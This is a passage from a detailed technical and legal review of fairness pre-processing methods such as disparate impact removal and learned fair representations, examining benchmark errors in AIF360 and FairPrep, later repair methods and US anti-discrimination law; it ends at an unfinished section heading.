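Oldfield and colleagues conclude that DIR has little effect on its own and that a repair that preserves ranks is not enough to correct entrenched disparities. But they calculated the ratio from the dataset's labels, which DIR doesn't change. AIF360's code copies the dataset and replaces only its features, so the ratio would have stayed at 0.360 however well the repair worked.

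The score for reweighing was just as predictable, because its weights are defined to give both groups the same positive rate. To learn how either method affects decisions, researchers have to train a classifier on the altered data. FairPrep can do this, but the published results cover only logistic regression on Adult, before and after reweighing.

The consistency score also raises the question of whether DIR altered the features at all. The score depends on each person's nearest neighbours, which the features determine. If a repair moves women's and men's values closer together, some people should get new neighbours. Yet the score after DIR matches the original to three decimals on Adult, COMPAS (0.595) and German Credit (0.661). Reweighing also leaves the score unchanged, as expected, because it doesn't alter the features. Optimized pre-processing, a fourth method in FairPrep that alters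 both features and labels, changed the score on all three datasets.

Three matches suggest that the features changed little or not at all, though a single match could be a coincidence. Perhaps the software scored the original file by mistake, or perhaps the columns contained nothing for DIR to repair. FairPrep's Adult data has 48,842 people, as does a simplified version in AIF360 that contains only yes-or-no columns. Oldfield and colleagues don't list their columns, but comparing the two files column by column would settle the matter.

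An AIF360 user ran into the same problem with the labels and suspected a bug. In *disparate impact remover has no effect on disparate impact metric*, JorritMontijn (2025) ran DIR on Adult with race as the protected attribute and got a ratio of 0.6037688 at both repair level 0 and repair level 1. The code calculates the ratio from the recorded incomes, so even a perfect repair would have given the same number. JorritMontijn also wrote that the fully repaired data were identical to the unrepaired data, but the ratio cannot show whether that is true.

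Documentation has added to the confusion. *BiMi Sheets* (Defrance, Bied and colleagues, 2025) presents 24 information sheets on fairness methods, and the one on AIF360's DIR says that the method changes the labels. Measuring the labels would be a sensible test if that were true, but DIR edits feature values. AIF360's reference page says this in one sentence, though Defrance, Bied and colleagues reported that they could not find a description of DIR's approach in the documentation.

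### Perfect scores from a constant label

LFR's scores in FairPrep did change, because AIF360's older interface replaces the labels with LFR's own predictions:

| | Share of positive labels, before and after | Ratio, before and after | Difference, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.239, 0.095 | 0.360, 0.601 | −0.195, −0.043 |
| COMPAS | 0.530, 0.031 | 0.788, 0.786 | −0.135, −0.008 |
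| German Credit | 0.700, 1 | 0.897, 1 | −0.075, 0 |

On German Credit, LFR labelled all 1,000 customers as good risks, including the 300 bad ones. Both groups then have a positive rate of 1, so the difference (0), the ratio (1) and consistency are all perfect. But a classifier trained on these labels can't learn to distinguish good risks from bad ones. At best it approves everyone, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5 against the true labels.

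Oldfield and colleagues counted 4,664 positive labels on Adult and 161 on COMPAS after LFR, although they write that it often removed all of them. LFR must still have changed at least 2,634 of the 5,278 COMPAS labels, about half.

The cut-off probably explains the direction of these changes. If strong pressure towards parity makes LFR give everyone nearly the same prediction, that prediction will be close to the base rate. On Adult the base rate is 0.24, well below the usual cut-off of 0.5, so most labels become negative. On German Credit it is 0.70, so most become positive. On COMPAS it is 0.53, close enough to the cut-off that a slightly lower prediction for everyone could turn nearly all the labels negative.

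The result on COMPAS also depends heavily on the measure. The difference between the groups nearly vanished but the ratio barely changed, because LFR gave a positive label to only about 3.7 percent of one group and 2.9 percent of the other. LFR would therefore look successful in a study that reported only the difference, but ineffective in one that reported only the ratio.

LFR's consistency score was 1 even on Adult and COMPAS, where its altered data still contained both labels. A high score was likely because FairPrep finds each person's neighbours in the altered data, and LFR derives both the new features and the new labels from the same few probabilities. People whose new features are close together therefore nearly always get the same label. In an AIF360 notebook, *demo lfr.ipynb*, three dimensions account for practically all the variation among LFR's reconstructed records, compared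 with 43 percent for the first three in the original data.

Another of FairPrep's measures, the "empirical difference", rose from 0.239 to 0.798 when LFR gave everyone in German Credit the same label. Oldfield and colleagues take high values of this measure as evidence that LFR's parity comes at the cost of data fidelity. But one can reproduce the number from the sizes of the groups alone. The dataset has 690 people coded as men and 310 coded as women, and none of them has a negative label after LFR. To avoid dividing by zero, the measure adds half a case to each count of positive and negative labels. The apparent rates of negative labels are then 0.5 / 691 for men and 0.5 / 311 for women, and the logarithm of their ratio is

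ln(691 / 311) = 0.798

With groups of equal size, the score would have been zero.

The average odds difference can also mislead, because it averages the gaps between groups in true positive rate and false positive rate, and these gaps can cancel out. If women's true positive rate is 20 points below men's and their false positive rate is 20 points above, the average is zero, although the classifier makes both kinds of mistake more often for women. In April 2024, a user objected on AIF360's public *Issues* page that the toolkit wrongly presents this metric as a relaxed form of equalized odds.

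It can even be unclear which protected attribute a test used. Oldfield and colleagues name race as the common choice for COMPAS, but their figures fit sex better. A ratio of 0.788 and a difference of −0.135 imply positive rates of about 0.50 for the disadvantaged group and 0.64 for the advantaged group. For the overall rate to be 0.53, about a fifth of defendants must be in the advantaged group. Women are about a fifth of the defendants in COMPAS, while the share of white defendants is much larger.

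### One default setting, several strengths

By default, AIF360 fits LFR with 5 prototypes and weights of 0.01 for reconstruction, 1 for prediction and 50 for parity. Only the proportions between the weights matter, and the default's 50-to-1 ratio of parity to prediction is within the range Zemel and colleagues tried, even though their parity weights went only up to 10. One of their combinations had the same ratio, with a parity weight of 5 and a prediction weight of 0.1, and their largest ratio was 100 to 1.

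This comparison assumes that the paper and the code scale the losses in the same way, and AIF360 itself has not always done so. Two versions of its LFR notebook fit the same number of people from Adult:

| | Older notebook | Current notebook |
|---|---|---|
| People | 34,189 | 34,189 |
| Prototypes | 5 | 10 |
| Weights for reconstruction, prediction and parity | 0.01, 1, 50 | 0.1, 1, 2 |
| Total loss at the last printed step | 15,083 | 0.64 |

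The older total of 15,083 makes sense only if the code added up the prediction loss over everyone, as the formulas in the LFR paper do. That total is about 0.44 per person. The parity loss cannot exceed 2, so even with a weight of 50 it could contribute at most 100, or less than 1 percent of the total. It therefore had almost no influence on how the older version of LFR was trained. In *demo lfr.ipynb*, the gap between women and men was 19.7 points in the original labels and 21.5 points in LFR's labels.

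In the current notebook, AIF360 averages the losses, so the same default parity weight of 50 would be extremely strong. Learning to tell high earners from low earners reduced the prediction loss by about 0.10, from 0.55 to 0.45. The final parity loss was 0.0095, which adds 0.019 to the total loss at the notebook's weight of 2 but 0.47 at the default weight of 50. At the default weight, giving everyone the same prediction would therefore produce a lower total loss than this solution. That fits FairPrep's results, although Oldfield and colleagues don't report which weights they used.

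A study described only as running AIF360's LFR "with default settings" could therefore have tested a version in which parity has almost no influence or one in which it outweighs nearly everything else. When losses are summed over the training examples, parity's influence also depends on the size of the dataset. The same weight of 50 counts about 49 times as much with 700 training examples from German Credit as with 34,189 from Adult.

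The software library Lale runs AIF360's LFR but swaps the two main default weights, using 1 for parity and 50 for prediction. Relative to prediction, parity therefore counts 2,500 times less than with AIF360's own defaults. AIF360 (2022) added a second LFR interface in version 0.5.0. According to AIF360's documentation, this interface has the usual default weights but stops after at most 200 iterations, rather than the first interface's 5,000. It returns altered features without new labels, so a benchmark that uses it trains on the real outcomes instead of LFR's predictions.

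The replaced labels can also distort measured accuracy. FairPrep alters the whole dataset before splitting it into training and test data. If a researcher did this with LFR and scored the classifier against the altered test labels, approving everyone in German Credit would appear to be 100 percent accurate. AIF360's current notebook avoids this by comparing LFR's predictions with the original test labels.

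### Which columns the method and the classifier see

Leaving the protected attribute among the features can undo a full repair. In the test score example, suppose people who originally scored above 550 get the favourable label. The repair turns a score of 550 into 475 for a woman and 700 for a man, so a classifier given each person's sex can use those scores as separate cut-offs and select the same people as before. AIF360 puts the protected column back after the repair, so a benchmark that trains on every column in its output may show no effect from DIR even though the repair worked.

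The LFR notebooks also leave the attribute in. Their 18 features include sex and race, so LFR can use a person's sex when it measures their distance from the prototypes. The other 16 are yes-or-no columns, seven for age bands and nine for education bands. With this version of Adult, DIR could not rank people by age in years or exact years of schooling. Angelozzi and Arcolezi suspected that their own coarse features did not meet DIR's requirements. Two studies can therefore both report results on Adult even though only one gave DIR features it could repair.

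Programs also differ in which columns they repair. AIF360's code passes the whole table to the repair function, including yes-or-no columns and categories coded as numbers, while MathWorks' version transforms only continuous features.

The same two programs treat test data differently. The MathWorks version applies the repair learned from the training data, whereas AIF360 calculates new quantiles from the test data. New quantiles can make DIR look better in a benchmark, because the test features get matching distributions in both groups even if the training quantiles would not have fit them.

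A researcher who forgets to repair the test data gets the opposite error. If a classifier learned a cut-off of 550 from repaired scores and the researcher applied it to the original scores, the ratio would be 0.003 instead of 1, as if there had been no repair.

### Cut-offs and chance

The same fitted model can look fairer or less fair depending on the cut-off. *demo lfr.ipynb* tried five of them on LFR's predictions for Adult, where the original labels had a difference of −0.197:

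| Cut-off | Statistical parity difference |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | −0.501 |
| 0.30 | −0.358 |
| 0.35 | −0.258 |
| 0.40 | −0.312 |
| 0.50 | −0.215 |

LFR made the disparity worse at every cut-off, although the notebook includes a statement that LFR reduced it. The gap doesn't narrow steadily as the cut-off rises, and is wider at 0.40 than at 0.35. With only five prototypes, many people have nearly the same prediction, so a small change in the cut-off can move a large group from one side to the other.

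FairPrep tries 99 cut-offs for each classifier, from 0.01 to 0.99, to find the best balance of fairness and accuracy. This is reasonable as long as every method gets the same treatment. If a test compared one method at its best cut-off with another at 0.5, some of the first method's apparent advantage would come from the search.

Chance also contributes to the disagreement. By default, AIF360 doesn't fix the random seed for LFR's starting point, so two runs on identical data can give different results. DIR has no random start, but its results depend on how the researcher splits the data. When Barrainkua and colleagues repeated their cross-validation on German Credit with age as the protected attribute, the gap in true positive rates varied more than accuracy did, and some methods were less stable than others.

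Averaging over ten test parts removes less of this uncertainty than it seems to. The ten classifiers share most of their training data, so their results are not independent. Barrainkua and colleagues correct for this by dividing the number of cases by

1 + (K − 1)ρ

where K is the number of parts and ρ is the correlation between their results. With K = 10 and a common approximation, ρ = 1/K = 0.1, the divisor is 1.9. Testing all 1,000 customers then carries about as much information as 526 independent cases.

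The true positive rate for women is calculated from only the roughly 200 women who are good risks, equivalent to about 106 independent cases. If the true positive rate is 80 percent for both sexes, the measured gap has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, so a benchmark on this dataset can't reliably rank two methods whose gaps differ by 3 points.

### Checks for a sound test

Equal tuning and identical classifiers for every method are not enough if the software does something other than what the researcher expects. These checks would catch the problems above:

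1. Compare the altered features with the originals. After a full DIR repair, each repaired feature should have nearly the same distribution in every group. If nothing changed, there is no point in training a classifier.
2. Run the software on invented data with a known answer. On the two bell curves of test scores, a full repair should raise the ratio from 0.003 to about 1 at a cut-off of 550.
3. Count the labels before and after. If the method changed any, train and score the classifier on purpose with either the new labels or the old ones, and always use the original labels for testing.
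4. Split the data before fitting anything, then apply what the method learned from the training data to the test features.
5. Remove the protected attribute from the classifier's inputs, and list the columns that remain and the ones the method repaired.
6. Measure disparity in the classifier's decisions. Report the selection rate of each group, so that readers can work out both the ratio and the difference, and put balanced accuracy beside them to expose a constant answer.
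7. Choose the cut-off on validation data by the same rule for every method. Comparing methods at the same overall selection rate shows whether one of them only looks fairer because it selects almost everyone or almost no one.
8. Repeat the test with many splits, and with several random starts per split for LFR. Include the runs that failed or returned a single class, because leaving them out makes an unstable method look reliable.
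9. Publish the software version, all the weights and whether the code sums or averages each loss. Without the last of these, another researcher can copy every setting and still run a different method.

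## Do later methods correct the faults of the first two?

Later methods correct the main faults of DIR and LFR, but they have drawbacks. Some repair combinations of features, where DIR repairs one feature at a time, but this requires more data, more computation and sometimes random changes to people's records. Others improve on LFR by replacing its few prototypes with neural networks, or by proving an upper bound on the disparity that a vendor can cause. Even the best of these bounds holds only for the population that the data came from.

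### Moving all features together

Optimal transport is the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with as little movement as possible. For a single feature, this means matching people of the same rank within their groups, as DIR does. Several features together have no single ranking, so del Barrio and colleagues match whole records between groups, choosing the matching with the smallest total squared distance. They then move both records in each pair to a point between the two.

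In the example of the degree and the licence, DIR changes nothing, although the two columns together reveal everyone's group. With equally large groups, joint transport could do this:

| Group A | Matched with, in group B | Both move to |
|---|---|---|
| Neither (0, 0) | Degree only (1, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| Both (1, 1) | Licence only (0, 1) | (0.5, 1) |

Half of each group now has each pair of values, so nobody can infer a person's group from the data. This repair keeps the licence and erases the degree. Another matching moves the data equally far but erases the licence instead. The method gives no basis for choosing between them, although an employer might prefer one.

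If there are more men than women, each woman has to share parts of several men. One option is to move her to the average of the resulting points, but then the groups' distributions don't match exactly. The other is to split her record into several weighted copies, which makes the two groups' repaired data identical. On 2,500 test records from Adult, the error rates and disparate impact ratios were:

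| Repair | Error, logistic regression | Ratio | Error, random forest | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6% | 0.50 | 16.8% | 0.48 |
| Each feature separately, as in DIR | 21.3% | 0.94 | 21.5% | 1.09 |
| Joint, with averages | 21.8% | 0.94 | 22.7% | 1.10 |
| Joint, with split records | 20.8% | 1.00 | 20.5% | 1.00 |

Joint repair was more accurate than separate repair only with split records, by about half a percentage point for logistic regression and one point for the random forest. Chance could explain much of this difference, because an error rate of 21 percent on 2,500 people has a standard error of about 0.8 points. The ratios were perfect because the two groups' test data were identical by construction. The researchers also trained the classifiers on unrepaired data, whereas a vendor would normally train on repaired data.

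A second proposal in the same paper, random repair, has a clearer advantage. It fully repairs each person's record with probability λ and otherwise leaves it alone. The total variation distance between the groups is then at most 1 − λ, so at λ = 0.9 no classifier can select them at rates more than 10 percentage points apart. Partial geometric repair can leave the two groups completely separate at the same λ.

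To raise the ratio to 0.8 on Adult, logistic regression needed λ = 0.3 with random repair, with an error of 20.7 percent, and λ = 0.55 with geometric repair, with an error of 21.4 percent. The random forest needed λ = 0.5 with either method, and its error was 19.3 percent with random repair and 20.8 percent with geometric repair. The drawback of random repair is that two women with identical records may be given different data by chance.

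### Making joint repair practical

Joint transport takes more computation than DIR, which only has to sort each column. Its matching has one unknown for every pair of a woman and a man, or over a million unknowns for the 2,500 test records and more than 500 million for all of Adult. Joint transport also requires the user to choose a scale for each feature, because capital gains in dollars would otherwise outweigh age in years.

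*Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier* (Xu and Strohmer, 2022) reduces the computation by using only affine maps, which can shift, stretch and rotate the data but not bend them. These maps require only each group's averages, spreads and correlations, so a computer can find them quickly even when the data have many features.

In the earlier example, two test scores had a correlation of 0.8 in group A and zero in group B, and an employer using DIR's output selected 14.6 percent of group A and 7.9 percent of group B. If the scores are jointly normal, the optimal affine repair gives both groups a correlation of about 0.45, and the employer's rule selects 11.4 percent of each. Affine repair would not remove other differences, for instance if both groups had the same averages, spreads and correlations but one group's scores formed two clusters and the other's formed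 one.

Xu and Strohmer also prove which partial repairs give the lowest prediction error for a given disparity. But they measure disparity by transport distance, which can be small even when a cut-off separates the groups completely, so their result does not fix the weakness of geometric repair.

A matching also covers only the people in the dataset, so a new applicant has no partner. *A proposal of smooth interpolation to optimal transport for restoring biased data* (2025) extends joint repair to new data by fitting a smooth map through the matched points.

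### Repairing each feature given the earlier ones

Johndrow and Lum (2017), in *An algorithm for removing sensitive information*, keep DIR's use of ranks but change whom each person is ranked against. They put the features in some order and repair the first one much as DIR does. For every later feature, they compare a person only with people who have the same group and the same repaired values so far:

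x̃ⱼ = Fⱼ⁻¹( Fⱼ(xⱼ | s, x̃₁, …, x̃ⱼ₋₁) )

The inner function gives the person's rank in this narrower comparison, and Fⱼ⁻¹ converts that rank into a value from the whole population's distribution. Then neither the group nor the earlier repaired features help predict the new value, so the full set of repaired features is independent of the group.

In the example with two tests, measure each score in standard deviations from the mean. Someone in group A who scored 1 on both tests did only slightly better on the second than the first predicted, so the repaired second score is

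(1 − 0.8 × 1) / 0.6 = 0.33

where 0.6 is the spread that remains once the first score is known. In group B the first score predicts nothing, so a second score of 1 stays at 1. After the repair the tests are unrelated in both groups, and the employer's rule selects 7.9 percent of each.

However, the repaired column no longer ranks people within a group by their actual scores. Someone in group A who scored 0 and then 0.5 gets a repaired second score of 0.83, ahead of the person who scored 1 on both. The order in which features are repaired also affects the result, although Johndrow and Lum call it arbitrary. In the degree and licence example, repairing the degree first turns the licence column into coin flips, and repairing the licence first does the same to the degree column.

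The method can handle yes-or-no columns, because it ranks tied people at random, and it can protect a continuous attribute such as parental income. But someone has to model how each feature depends on the group and on all the earlier features. Johndrow and Lum chose these models by hand and advise against automating that choice, since a poor model leaves information about the group in the data.

A simulation of 10,000 people compared conditional repair with feature-by-feature repair. The second feature rose much faster with the first in one group than in the other. After feature-by-feature repair, the group with the faster rise had far more very high predictions than the other group. Conditional repair made the two groups' distributions of predictions nearly identical.

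Johndrow and Lum then applied conditional repair to the COMPAS data, with race as the protected attribute and six features. The AUC of a random forest predicting rearrest fell only from 0.72 to 0.71, and predicted risk had nearly the same distribution in every racial group. Among people who were not rearrested, the share wrongly flagged fell from 24 to 18 percent for African Americans but rose from 13 to 22 percent for white defendants. Johndrow and Lum checked the repaired columns for dependence only in pairs, so they could have missed a pattern that involves race and two features at once.

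### Training against an adversary

A neural network can describe people in much finer detail than LFR's 10 or 30 prototypes, but it needs another way to hide the group. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, use a second network for this. Two of the team, Pitassi and Zemel, had also worked on LFR, and the objective has a similar form:

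α × (prediction loss) + β × (reconstruction loss) + γ × (adversary's success)

An encoder turns each record into a representation. From that representation, one network predicts the label, another rebuilds the record, and a third, the adversary, predicts the group. Training alternates between adjusting the encoder and the first two networks to lower the total loss and adjusting the adversary to raise it.

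For parity, the adversary's success is 1 − 2 × BER. As in the certification test, no vendor can create a gap in selection rates larger than the success of the best possible adversary. LFR's parity term sets no such limit for the vector of probabilities. But the adversary produced by training improves in small steps and may not be the best possible one, so a stronger predictor may later find what it missed.

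*Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (Gupta, Ferber and colleagues, 2021) found this problem in several adversarial methods. A classifier trained directly on the representation could fail to predict the group, yet succeed easily after standard scaling, which subtracts each column's average and divides by its standard deviation. Suppose the representation is 0.5001 for every woman and 0.5002 for every man. A network may barely respond to such a small difference, but if the groups are equally large, scaling turns the values into −1 and 1. Some of these methods also led to larger disparities than a network with no fairness constraint.

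Madras and colleagues' main evidence comes from reusing an encoder's output for new tasks, which Zemel and colleagues had tried only once. They trained an encoder on Heritage Health to hide whether patients were over 70, then used its output to predict ten kinds of insurance claim that were not used in the training. The gap in error rates between the two age groups was on average about 20 percent smaller than with classifiers trained on the original data. On seven of the ten tasks, it was the smallest among the five methods compared.

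A separate network could still predict the age group from this representation with 76.1 percent accuracy. Always guessing the larger group would be right about 74 percent of the time, and accuracy was 78.7 percent with a representation trained without a fairness constraint. Some information about age was likely to remain, because the encoder had learned to hide age only among patients with the same label.

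Madras and colleagues did not compare their method with LFR, so the direct evidence favoring adversarial methods over LFR is still the earlier experiment by Edwards and Storkey. Kenfack and colleagues applied the idea to newer models for tabular data in 2026.

### Limiting information about the group

Because an adversary's failure proves little, Gupta and colleagues aim to limit the mutual information I(Z; S) between the representation and the group directly. They prove that a small value limits the gap in selection rates for any classifier. With two equally large groups and a small gap, their bound is approximately

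gap ≤ √(8 × I(Z; S))

Low mutual information between the representation and the group is a weaker assurance than it sounds. With natural logarithms, a representation that fully reveals the group has a mutual information of 0.693. A value of 0.005 is less than 1 percent of that, but the bound still allows a gap of 20 points. A tighter proof, using the total variation distance, would halve this to 10 points.

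To limit the information during training, they split it into two parts:

I(Z; S) = I(Z; X) − I(Z; X | S)

The first part is everything the representation reveals about a person's record X, and the second is what it reveals about the record once the group is known. They use an upper bound for the first and a lower bound for the second, which together give an upper bound on the difference, I(Z; S). In most of their experiments, though, they subtract the second part twice because this works better, so the result is no longer an upper bound.

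Gupta and colleagues also change the prediction term. LFR's prediction term rewards any information about the label, including differences between groups, so it conflicts with the parity term. The new term rewards only information that helps predict the label within each group. In their experiments, this change reduced the gap between groups with less loss of accuracy.

To compare methods, they combined each method's accuracy and parity over many settings into one score, where 1 is the best. On Adult, their method scored 0.307, the next best 0.251, and the method of Madras and colleagues 0.155. On Heritage Health, theirs scored 0.319 and the next best 0.202. They did not test LFR. The bound on the gap is sound, but the true mutual information can only be estimated from a finite dataset, so a vendor's customers would have to trust an estimate.

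### A ceiling that one can calculate

Jovanović and colleagues solve this problem by allowing only a limited number of representations. Their method, FARE, uses a decision tree to sort people into cells, and everyone in a cell gets the same representation. They train the tree to separate positive from negative labels while keeping the two groups well mixed.

With a limited number of cells, the best adversary's strategy is known, which is to guess the overrepresented group in each cell. The only remaining uncertainty is whether the people counted are typical of the population, and standard confidence intervals account for that.

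Suppose the groups are equally large, and every cell is split 52 to 48 in favour of one group or the other. The gap in the observed data is then at most 4 points. But if each cell contains only 100 people, the larger group's true share could be as high as 62 percent, which would put the ceiling on the gap at 24 points. With 10,000 people per cell, the share could be as high as about 53 percent, and the ceiling would be 6 points. FARE's further allowance for having many cells would raise both ceilings.

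FARE's certificate states, with 95 percent confidence, that no classifier using these representations has a gap in selection rates above the ceiling. It makes no assumption about the type of classifier or the vendor's intentions. It does assume that:

- the tree stays fixed, and most of the calculation uses people who played no part in building it
- these people and the future applicants are independent draws from the same population
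- the vendor has no other data about the applicants

In one test on Heritage Health, a classifier with 79.3 percent accuracy had a gap of 26.2 points, below FARE's ceiling of 39.1 points. The researchers trained 24 more classifiers on the same representations, half of them to discriminate as much as possible, and all had gaps below the ceiling. The ceilings were sometimes much looser when FARE's representations were used for new tasks. For five medical conditions, representations with an observed gap of at most 5 points had ceilings between 12 and 57 points. Sorting people into cells also lowered accuracy by up to 1.5 points, even when the user did not ask for fairness.

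Jovanović and colleagues did not test LFR, and they exclude its prototypes from their definition because the assignment is random. Yet the same calculation would work for randomly drawn prototypes, which also take only a few possible values. This coarseness makes this kind of certificate possible, though it also lowers LFR's accuracy. Certifying more detailed representations requires stronger assumptions. Fair normalizing flows, which hid the group best in Parikh and colleagues' 2026 audit, also come with a bound, but it requires an accurate estimate of the whole data distribution.

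### Can one representation be fair for every task?

Zemel and colleagues hoped that a single representation could make any classification algorithm fair. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) prove in *Impossibility results for fair representations* that no single representation can do this for every population.

Suppose a representation distinguishes two kinds of people, and a classifier selects the first kind and rejects the second. In a pool of applicants where all the women are of the first kind and all the men of the second, it would select every woman and no man. Only a representation that is the same for everybody rules out such disparities in every conceivable pool.

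Lechner and colleagues argue that such changes are routine, because applicants differ between universities, bank branches and years. One of their examples describes a representation built from 10,000 people in one group and 20,000 in the other, and a bank branch with 80 and 37 applicants. This example is weaker than it looks, because parity compares selection rates within each group. It can be affected by a change in the kinds of women or men who apply, but not by a change in the groups' sizes alone.

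They prove a further result for equalized odds, this time with a fixed population. Suppose a representation allows perfect predictions of both loan repayment and graduation. A lender could then use predicted graduation to decide on loans, and a university could use predicted repayment to decide on admissions. If the representation guarantees equalized odds for every classifier, both of these decisions must satisfy it. Lechner and colleagues show that this requires equal base rates across groups for both outcomes. (The proof overlooks a trivial exception, where one label is simply the reverse of the other.)

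This second result matters less for LFR and DIR, which aim at parity. Parity doesn't depend on the labels, so a guarantee of parity still holds when the task changes, as long as the applicants stay the same. Lechner and colleagues accept that parity can be achieved when the designer knows the population.

Their premises are also strict. The guarantee must cover vendors who want to discriminate, and the result for two tasks requires perfect accuracy on both. *Fair Representation* (2021) argues that a representation can guarantee approximate rather than exact fairness on several measures for unknown tasks. Tests by Madras and colleagues on ten insurance tasks show that a representation can reduce disparities on new tasks without any guarantee of removing them.

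The result about changing populations is harder to avoid, but a moderate change raises the ceiling on the gap only moderately. If the distribution of representations within each group shifts by at most t in total variation distance, the ceiling rises by at most 2t. A certified ceiling of 5 points would become 11 points after a shift of 3 points in each group. The impartial party can't know the size of the shift in advance, so it would have to keep collecting new applicants' group membership and recalculating the ceiling.

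## Is it lawful to alter data according to group membership?

In the United States, legality depends mainly on whether an applicant's own group membership is used in the decision. DIR always uses it, so in hiring it probably breaks a specific ban on adjusting test scores by race or sex. LFR can avoid that ban, but federal officials now argue that even neutral steps are discriminatory if their purpose is to change the balance between racial groups. European Union law expressly allows some uses of sensitive data to correct bias, under conditions that suit LFR better than DIR.

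### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of one of these characteristics, for instance by requiring a higher test score from men than from women. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice excludes one group more often than another without adequate justification, even if the employer did not intend it.

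The second doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), which the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel recounts in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). Duke Power required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. According to the 1960 census, 34 percent of white men and 12 percent of black men in North Carolina, where the company operated, had finished high school, a ratio of 0.35. Lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job well.

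Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. A claim now proceeds in three steps:

1. The person who sues shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer can defend the practice by demonstrating that it is job related and consistent with business necessity.
3. The person who sues can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

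A classifier trained on altered data could be such an alternative. But LFR greatly reduces accuracy in most benchmarks, so a classifier trained on its output would be hard to call equally effective. An employer could also object that the alternative is itself unlawful.

### The four-fifths rule is not a legal limit

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule in 1978, in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Enforcement agencies use the rule to decide when to treat a gap in selection rates as evidence of adverse impact. The rule is not part of Title VII, and the EEOC acknowledges that Title VII lets it make binding rules only about procedure, record-keeping and reporting.

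The guidelines also allow exceptions. A smaller gap can count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if the numbers are small. For example, if an employer hires 7 of 10 women and 9 of 10 men, the ratio is 0.78, but hiring one more woman would raise it to 0.89.

An employer with a ratio of 0.6 can win by showing business necessity, and one with a ratio of 0.85 can still lose. Feldman and colleagues' certificate shows only that a classifier's ratio is unlikely to fall below 0.8 at the selection rates it covers, not whether the features are related to the job, which may decide the case.

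### What Ricci allows an employer to do

*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the source of the firefighter data in the original DIR experiments, limits what an employer can do about a racial gap in exam results. On New Haven's exam for fire captains, 64 percent of white candidates passed, compared with 37.5 percent each of black and Hispanic candidates, a ratio of 0.59. The city feared a disparate impact suit and discarded the results of this exam and another for lieutenants. Firefighters who had done well sued for disparate treatment and won.

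The Supreme Court held that an employer may take such a race-based step only if it has a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. Failing the four-fifths rule was not enough, because the city would have been liable only if the exams were not job related or if it had refused an equally valid alternative with less impact. So a company can't justify using DIR solely by showing that its current classifier's ratio fails the four-fifths rule.

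The Court did allow employers to consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. Much of the legal argument about LFR and DIR depends on whether altering data is more like designing a test or more like changing its results.

### DIR and the ban on adjusting scores

The Civil Rights Act of 1991 also banned a practice that closely resembles DIR. The US Employment Service had been converting aptitude test scores into percentiles within racial groups before it referred people to employers. Section 703(l) of Title VII, which the 1991 Act added, forbids employers to adjust the scores of employment-related tests, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

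DIR also converts scores according to rank within a group, so a man and a woman with the same original score end up with different converted scores. If the score comes from a hiring test, this is hard to distinguish from adjusting scores on the basis of sex.

The main counterargument is that the ban concerns the selection of applicants, and DIR alters training data. The employer is no longer deciding whether to hire the past applicants in those records, so changing a copy of their scores to train a better classifier takes nothing from them. On this view, the repair is part of designing the selection procedure.

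This argument covers only DIR's repair of the training data. The employer also has to repair each new applicant's score, which changes the result of someone whose application is pending. Repairing only the training data is easier to defend but doesn't achieve the parity that DIR is meant to produce.

An employer could also argue that many features, such as working hours or years of education, are not test results. The ban on altering test scores may then not apply to them, but the general ban on disparate treatment still does, because two applicants with identical records receive different values because of their sex. The score ban does not cover lenders either, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids them to discriminate by race or sex.

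The ban has no exception for correcting a test that may understate one group's ability. In *Ricci*, the Supreme Court noted that the ban would have prohibited New Haven from grouping close scores together, after seeing the results, to make minority candidates' scores appear higher.

A user who ranks people within schools instead of within racial groups faces less legal risk. The Texas Top 10% Rule works this way. In 2024 the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to a similar policy at a selective public high school in Virginia, which reserves places for the best students at each middle school. But this repair equalizes selection rates between schools, so it closes a racial gap only to the extent that the gap comes from differences between schools.

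### LFR with and without the applicant's group

LFR with group-specific feature weights has the same problem as DIR, because a woman and a man with the same record can get different predictions. If one of the features is a hiring test, the employer has arguably altered its result on the basis of sex. Even if no feature is a hiring test, the different predictions are disparate treatment.

If LFR uses the same weights for every group and the record leaves out the protected attribute, people with the same record get the same probabilities. The employer uses group membership only to place the prototypes, before any new applicants apply. This resembles the test design that *Ricci* permits. It also has support from *Hayden v. County of Nassau* (1999), where a federal appeals court accepted a police exam whose designers had chosen its components partly to reduce the racial gap, because the county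 scored every applicant the same way.

The opposing argument is that LFR's parity term exists to bring the groups' assignments closer together, so an employer that uses it has deliberately changed who gets hired with race or sex in mind. The Office of Legal Counsel takes this view of race, arguing that even a neutral action taken to alter the racial balance is intentional discrimination against the group that loses by it. It cites a dissent from the Supreme Court's refusal to hear the Virginia case in support, so the Court has not settled the point.

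The same distinction applies to the alternatives:

| Method | Uses the applicant's own group at decision time | Position in US hiring |
|---|---|---|
| DIR | Yes | Probably violates the score ban if a feature is a hiring test; otherwise still open to a disparate treatment claim |
| LFR with group-specific weights | Yes | As for DIR |
| LFR with shared weights but sex or race in the record, as in the AIF360 notebooks | Yes | Open to a disparate treatment claim |
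| LFR with shared weights and no protected attribute in the record | No | Defensible as test design, but open to attack because of its purpose |
| Reweighing, with a classifier that does not see the group | No | As for the previous row |
| Separate cut-offs for each group | Yes | The score ban expressly forbids them for employment tests |

Setting a separate cut-off for each group was the most accurate way to reduce a gap in Cruz and Hardt's large comparison, but it is also the method that Congress most clearly prohibited in hiring.

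### Do group-blind methods discriminate through proxies?

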